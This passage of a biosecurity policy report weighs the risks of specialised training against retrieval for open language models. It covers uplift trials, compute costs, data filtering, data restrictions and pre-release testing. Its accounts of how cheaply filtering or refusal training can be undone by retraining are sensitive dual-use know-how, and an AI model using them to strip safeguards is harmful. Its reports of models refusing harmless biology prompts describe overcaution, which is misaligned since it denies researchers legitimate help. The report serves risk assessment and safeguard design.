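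The models also gave wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the conversations and laboratory notebooks from Active Site's trial. They focused on an early part of the cloning task, choosing the right materials and method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with models as choosing correctly because their requests included the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole group.

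Lack of hands-on skill therefore explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, and they handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might show more uplift because of these improvements alone.

Specialised training could also prevent such mistakes. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in this kind of analysis, but newer general models have improved too.

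### What models added to search

The control groups in these trials could search the internet, so access to documents can't explain why people with models did better on written questions. For those tasks, at least, the fact that people can already search is not enough to dismiss the risk. The models might have helped people find the right documents or understand and combine them, or they might have supplied answers from knowledge stored in their parameters.

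One task in Zhang and colleagues' trial came close to separating finding knowledge from understanding it. Both groups received the most important paper for a long virology problem, and the models' advantage disappeared. People with only the internet scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the models had less to contribute because participants had to read the paper but not search for it. If so, the models helped with this kind of task mainly by finding the right knowledge, and these technically trained participants could read the paper about as well without help.

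One task with about 15 participants is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the participants' version, and models sometimes refused to help. People without a technical background might have gained more from having a model explain the paper.

The scores of models working alone suggest that they relied on stored knowledge and reasoning. On the shorter written tests, the models answered from a single prompt, apparently without searching. They still scored almost twice as high on molecular biology as people who had both models and the internet. The models had probably learned much of the necessary biology in training.

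Participants most often named explanations and finding information as the most useful kinds of help, but their accounts don't establish which kind mattered. When Zhang and colleagues had a model analyse the written responses, the clearest differences were more correction of major errors and more lists of sources. Independent research and explanation did not change significantly. In the laboratory trial, people with models requested their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

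### A trial of specialised training

None of the trials found so far compares people using a specialised model with people using the base model and retrieval. The participants who were given models used general ones and could also search, so the results combine the effects of stored knowledge and retrieved text.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows one way to compare two models. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave everyone eight hours to work on the same harmless programming task. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Measuring time this way can reveal a benefit even when both groups eventually succeed.

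The same approach could test specialised training on a harmless subject, such as repairing low-voltage electronic instruments. Researchers would train an open model on service manuals and engineering papers, and give the specialised model and the base model the same instruction tuning. One group would use the specialised model and another the base model, both with the same search tool and documents. A third group would search the documents and the internet without a model, and a fourth would use the best current general model with the same search tool.

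Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could tell whether they had a model. In the main comparison here, both groups would use a model through the same interface, so neither participants nor graders would need to know which model each group had.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that a practical task be safe, difficult enough that few people succeed without a model, typical of the skill being tested, divided into separate parts, and objectively scored. Instrument repair can meet all five conditions. Participants could look up a specification, diagnose a fault from its symptoms, and then make a repair, which an electrical test would score as pass or fail. Anyone who failed one part could still attempt the next. Some faults should come from engineers' unpublished experience, as the protocols in OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench did, so that no document describes them.

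For half the problems, the researchers would also supply the right pages. If the specialised model's lead disappeared on those problems, a better search tool could probably replace the training. If the lead remained, training must have improved something else, such as how well the model interpreted the pages or guided the repair.

The trial should include people with experience in neighbouring fields as well as novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that such people may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows. Someone who can specialise a model is unlikely to be a novice at everything, though novices could download a model that someone else had specialised.

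If about 40% of attempts succeeded, a study would need roughly 1,500 answers from each group to reliably detect a five-point difference, and more if each person answered several questions. The written tests in Zhang and colleagues' trial produced about 400 answers in total. Repairs give feedback within minutes, but a biological experiment can take days to fail, so a positive result would need a follow-up with a harmless laboratory task like the one at Los Alamos.

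Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. That schedule depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. A trial of an open-weight model would have to finish before release to affect the decision to release it.

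## What each method costs and what it means for safeguards

The computing for continued pretraining of a small open model costs a few thousand dollars, and retrieval costs far less for anyone with a modest number of questions. Price therefore does little to limit the use of either method. Suitable text, and the skill to choose it and check the results, are harder to get than the money.

### Computing costs of further training

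A standard rule estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. RedSage, the security model built by Suryanto and colleagues, has 8 billion parameters, and its main stage of continued pretraining used 11.7 billion tokens. That requires

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (11.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations.

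The project used Nvidia's A100 processors, which can each perform at most 312 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a good rate for training, a single A100 would need about 1,250 hours.

Suryanto and colleagues themselves estimate that the first stage took about 3,200 processor-hours, with 32 processors running for 100 hours, which means the processors reached only about 16% of top speed. Part of the shortfall comes from a memory-saving setting that repeats some calculations and adds about a third to the work. The rule also leaves out the extra work of relating distant tokens in long passages, and processors lose time exchanging data. A second stage on selected documents took 320 processor-hours and later tuning took 576, for a total of 4,096.

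At $2 an hour, the whole project would cost about $8,200. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) gives $2 as a representative price for the H100, a newer and faster processor. Maiwald and colleagues assume $4 an hour for an H100 running at 34% of its top speed. Under their assumptions, RedSage's main stage would take about 470 H100 hours and cost less than $1,900.

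The cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters, and the estimates below apply this rule to larger models trained on the same 11.7 billion tokens. The lower cost assumes training at 40% of top speed, and the higher assumes RedSage's actual speed.

| Parameters | Operations | A100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1,250–3,200 | $2,500–$6,400 |
| 32 billion | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 5,000–12,800 | $10,000–$26,000 |
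| 70 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 10,900–28,000 | $22,000–$56,000 |
| 405 billion | 2.8 × 10²² | 63,000–162,000 | $127,000–$324,000 |

Even the estimate in the last row is well below the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker in its gpt-oss tests. Many of the largest open models also use only some of their parameters for each token. The rule counts only those parameters, so these models need fewer operations than their size suggests, though they still need enough processors to hold every parameter. But each estimate covers one successful run, and a team may need several attempts.

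### Data and evaluation

Preparing the text can take more computing than training on it. Suryanto and colleagues started with 17.2 trillion tokens of web text and used a classifier with roughly 150 million parameters to pick out the security material, about half a percent of the total. The classifier needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. If it read every document in full, the filtering took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly nine times as many as the main training stage. The 4,096 hours don't include the filtering. After adding general text and removing duplicates, the team had 46.8 billion tokens but trained on only a quarter of them to limit the cost.

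A smaller project could skip the web crawl. RedSage's hand-selected documents produced nearly all of its gain from pretraining, and the stage that used them would cost about $640 in processor time at $2 an hour. But selecting such documents takes people who know the field, and their time may cost far more.

O'Brien and colleagues make a similar argument about biology. Someone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can cheaply continue for thousands more, so they expect the main constraint to be good training text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full retraining run in O'Brien's study cost only about $50 in computing. By contrast, the tests and document collections for WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only proxies for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that truly hazardous material would be harder to collect, but they say that how the effort spent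 on a collection affects the result is not well understood.

The data used to train an AI model can cost far more than the computing. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million in 2021 and could now cost as little as $50,000. The public database of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion to build. That cost doesn't limit later users, because anyone can download the database for free. Expensive data restricts misuse only while it isn't publicly available.

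Evaluation adds another cost. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a comparison of search systems, the largest expense was testing the generated answers, which cost $815 for 456 combinations of system and question, or about $1.80 each. Trials with people cost far more, and Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Someone who skips evaluation saves the money but can't tell whether the training worked. Several studies described earlier found that training had made a model no better or even worse.

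### The running cost of retrieval

Setting up retrieval and keeping its index current both cost very little. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) gives a price of $0.02 per million tokens for turning text into searchable vectors. At that price, indexing RedSage's 850 million tokens of selected documents would cost $17. The vulnerability records in RedSage's corpus average 310 tokens, so adding 300 daily would cost about a fifth of a cent per day. These figures exclude the time people spend cleaning documents and fixing bad searches, which is probably the larger expense.

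The recurring cost comes mainly from longer prompts. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* used about 8,500 input tokens per question, which cost just under half a cent with a small OpenAI model. Putting the whole documents in the prompt took 248,000 tokens and cost about five cents.

Repeated searching makes each answer more expensive. Two systems compared in *SPARC-RAG* (2026) used between about 3,000 and 19,000 tokens per question, depending on the method, model and test. Some systems in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* called the language model 10 to 15 times per question. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models to search the literature and report on a technique for preparing clinical samples. An expert in the technique gave the highest ratings to two reports from open models, which cost $0.05 and $0.99.

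Retrieval would cost as much as RedSage's $8,200 of training after about 1.6 million questions at half a cent each, or about 4,600 questions at $1.80 each. The real break-even points are higher because running a specialised model also costs money.

Accuracy often matters more than either expense. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, calculated the expected cost of getting a correct answer as

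(G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S)).

Sturm and colleagues compared the costs of retrieval and fine-tuning on questions about cars. They assumed that checking an answer costs $0.10 and having a person answer instead costs $1. They also included the cost of running the system, the chance that its answer is right, and the chance that the user tries again after a wrong answer. Retrieval cost the most per request but the least per correct answer, because people had less work to do. On a harder set of questions, using an unadapted model cost $1.43 per task, more than the $1 cost of having a person do the work alone.

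The study trained models on questions and answers, so it doesn't directly measure the value of continued pretraining. But the formula helps show when a remaining gain would be worth paying for. If users never try again, the expected cost is G + V + H(1 − S), so a five-point gain in accuracy saves 0.05 × H per question, where H is the cost of a wrong answer. Training that costs $8,200 would then pay for itself after 164,000 questions if each wrong answer costs $1, or after 164 if each costs $1,000, as a failed experiment might.

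### Coding agents and the skill barrier

Further training also requires technical skill, which may be a weaker barrier than it used to be. Righetti and colleagues, writing in 2026 for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argue that coding agents let less experienced people modify models. To test this, one of them, an AI engineer with no biology background, used a coding agent to retrain an open genomic model over a weekend for about $760. They judge that the retrained model adds little risk today because better public models already exist.

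The case study supports the argument only modestly. It had no comparison group working without an agent, and the engineer already knew how to train models. The agent needed repeated prompting and had published training code to work from. The retrained model's improvement on data it had not seen was not statistically significant, although the run stopped before training had levelled off.

Coding agents could also weaken controls on closed models. If a developer keeps a biological tool private, an agent might be able to rebuild it from the published description. The UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests this.

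A coding agent can help with the software for training language models more readily than with judging which text is worth using or whether an answer is right. Those judgements may become easier as models improve, so treating them as a lasting barrier would be risky for an assessor. Righetti and colleagues recommend putting more effort into physical controls, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which don't depend on how someone gained their expertise.

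### Filtering training data

The main safeguards act on different parts of the problem, and few of them limit both methods.

| Safeguard | Effect on further training | Effect on retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Leaves more knowledge to restore | Little, if the documents are available |
| Restricting sensitive data | Removes material to train on | Removes material to search |
| Controls at search and hosting providers | Applies to rented computing | Applies to online services |
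| Testing with search before release | May change the release decision | May change the release decision |

Filtering is the only one of these that changes the open model itself, and it is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used 0.83% as many operations as training the model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which costs roughly $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Supporters argue that filtering lasts longer than refusal training, which others can undo quickly. Critics point out that its protection depends heavily on the missing text staying unavailable. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release a model's parameters, but the institute found in its own work on protein models that the protection did not necessarily survive further training. Righetti and colleagues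 say developers should no longer rely on filtering alone.

O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour. A fact about a pathogen may appear in only a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests from many kinds of text. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes less resistant to misuse. A filtered model therefore still needs other safeguards against harmful requests that don't require specialist knowledge.

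The filtering in commercial models is hard to judge. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering, but none says precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. An assessor therefore can't tell whether a low closed-book score means that the model lacks the knowledge or that the test failed to bring it out.

### Restricting the most sensitive data

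Data restrictions can limit both methods, because training on a document and searching it both require access to it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels. The lowest level covers the vast majority of data and has no restrictions. Controls become stricter as data becomes more likely to give a model dangerous abilities, such as predicting which changes would make a pandemic virus worse.

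At the higher levels, approved scientists would run their programs on the data inside a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. The environment would also block the export of models trained on the most hazardous material. Health researchers in England, Wales and the United States already use similar systems for patient records, though not for large AI training runs.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that releasing a model openly is less worrying if the data needed to retrain it for harm is well protected. An international group of more than 100 researchers has endorsed controls on such data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues published a related article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, in *Science* in 2026.

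The proposal would have less effect on the language models compared here. It mainly covers new experimental data, such as annotated genetic sequences, which biological models learn from directly. Language models learn from papers and other prose, much of it already public. Restricting papers would affect far more people and raise harder questions about free expression, and it would not remove the copies people already have.

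Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. They based their levels on the assumption that a model needs closely related data to learn an ability, but some models predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses spread and survive. If models can generalise that far from less sensitive data, restricting a narrow set of data will protect less than its supporters hope.

Restrictions could also slow useful research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a researcher who praises the proposal, raises this concern about the early days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That exemption helps only after officials recognise the outbreak, but scientists may need to share data before then.

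Politics may be an obstacle too. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that the proposal came while the Trump administration was urging AI developers to move fast. The White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets, so decisions about which data to include will matter more as the mission grows.

### Controls at search and hosting providers

Search engines, scientific databases and companies that run models for others can see some of what users do. They could limit bulk downloads, log access, or look for suspicious patterns, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest for sensitive data. Controls on search would mostly affect retrieval, while controls on rented processors could also affect further training.

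These controls don't apply to someone running an open model on their own machine. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policymakers, points out that a locally run model has no built-in monitoring, although a company hosting the same model may monitor it. Provider controls could still catch careless users and slow misuse, but they can't support a claim that an open model is safe to release.

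Ordinary search is especially hard to control because harmless and harmful research can begin with the same question. There seems to be little published work on how search companies should tell them apart. Closed models have the same problem and often refuse legitimate requests. In bede.im's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question about clinical samples on safety grounds, while every other model answered it. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of a set of harmless biology prompts, rising to 57% in early November. Heavy blocking may push researchers towards open models, where the provider has no control.

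### Testing open models with search attached

Testing an open model with search before release can show how capable it becomes with documents in its prompt, and so affect whether and how the developer releases it. Testing doesn't prevent anyone from using either method afterwards. Testing with search is very important for filtered models, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance closed-book but did well when given the right abstract.

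A developer of large models could afford to test both methods on at least some releases. At $1.80 per answer, 1,000 questions with elaborate search would cost about $1,800, and retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on a harmless specialist corpus would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Testing with search alone would miss any further gain from retraining, like the 9 to 10 points that Han and colleagues found on clinical documents.

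One objection is that results depend on the search tool as much as on the model. A weak tool makes the model look safer than it is, and a live web search can find the test questions or return different pages next month. Using the same fixed collection of harmless documents for every model would make scores comparable. Adding oracle retrieval, which gives the model the relevant documents directly, would show how much a better search could help. Another objection is that people can already search for themselves. Assessors could address this by comparing the model's score with the scores of people who have the same tool.

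Developers' biological tests are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting differ, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. Righetti and colleagues report that more than 100 researchers have endorsed pre-release safety tests for specialised biological models, but that developers have run them for fewer than 2.5% of releases.

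SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes thorough testing of a closed model over nearly three weeks. SecureBio had access to several versions of OpenAI's model, including one with its biological safeguards removed. An early version with the external filters switched off rarely refused one set of hazardous requests, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. The developer of an open model could make the same correction before release, but users could remove it.

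### A restricted store for trusted users

Filtering is weak against retrieval, but that weakness could be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter hazardous knowledge out of a model and keep it in a separate database. Only trusted users' questions would trigger a search of the database. A vaccine researcher could then get help with sensitive material that the model had never learned.

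The company could update the store, record each search, and withdraw a user's access at any time. The store might hold the middle of SecureBio's three categories of biology questions, which covers risky topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss. The company could leave out the narrow group of highest-risk topics, and harmless biology would remain available to everyone.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related, existing programme that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a specialised biology model. The programme controls access to a model rather than a database, but both kinds of control require deciding whom to trust. GovAI notes that safety evaluations cover such programmes less consistently than ordinary public use.

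A store would also gather hazardous material in one place, which would make it an attractive target for theft, and an approved user could leak what they retrieved. The model might also use the documents less well than one that had learned the subject in training. Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this last problem. Some training methods confine sensitive knowledge to a small set of parameters, which a company can keep in the version for trusted users and delete from the version it gives everyone else. The second version could even be an open model, although further training or retrieval might restore some of the deleted knowledge.
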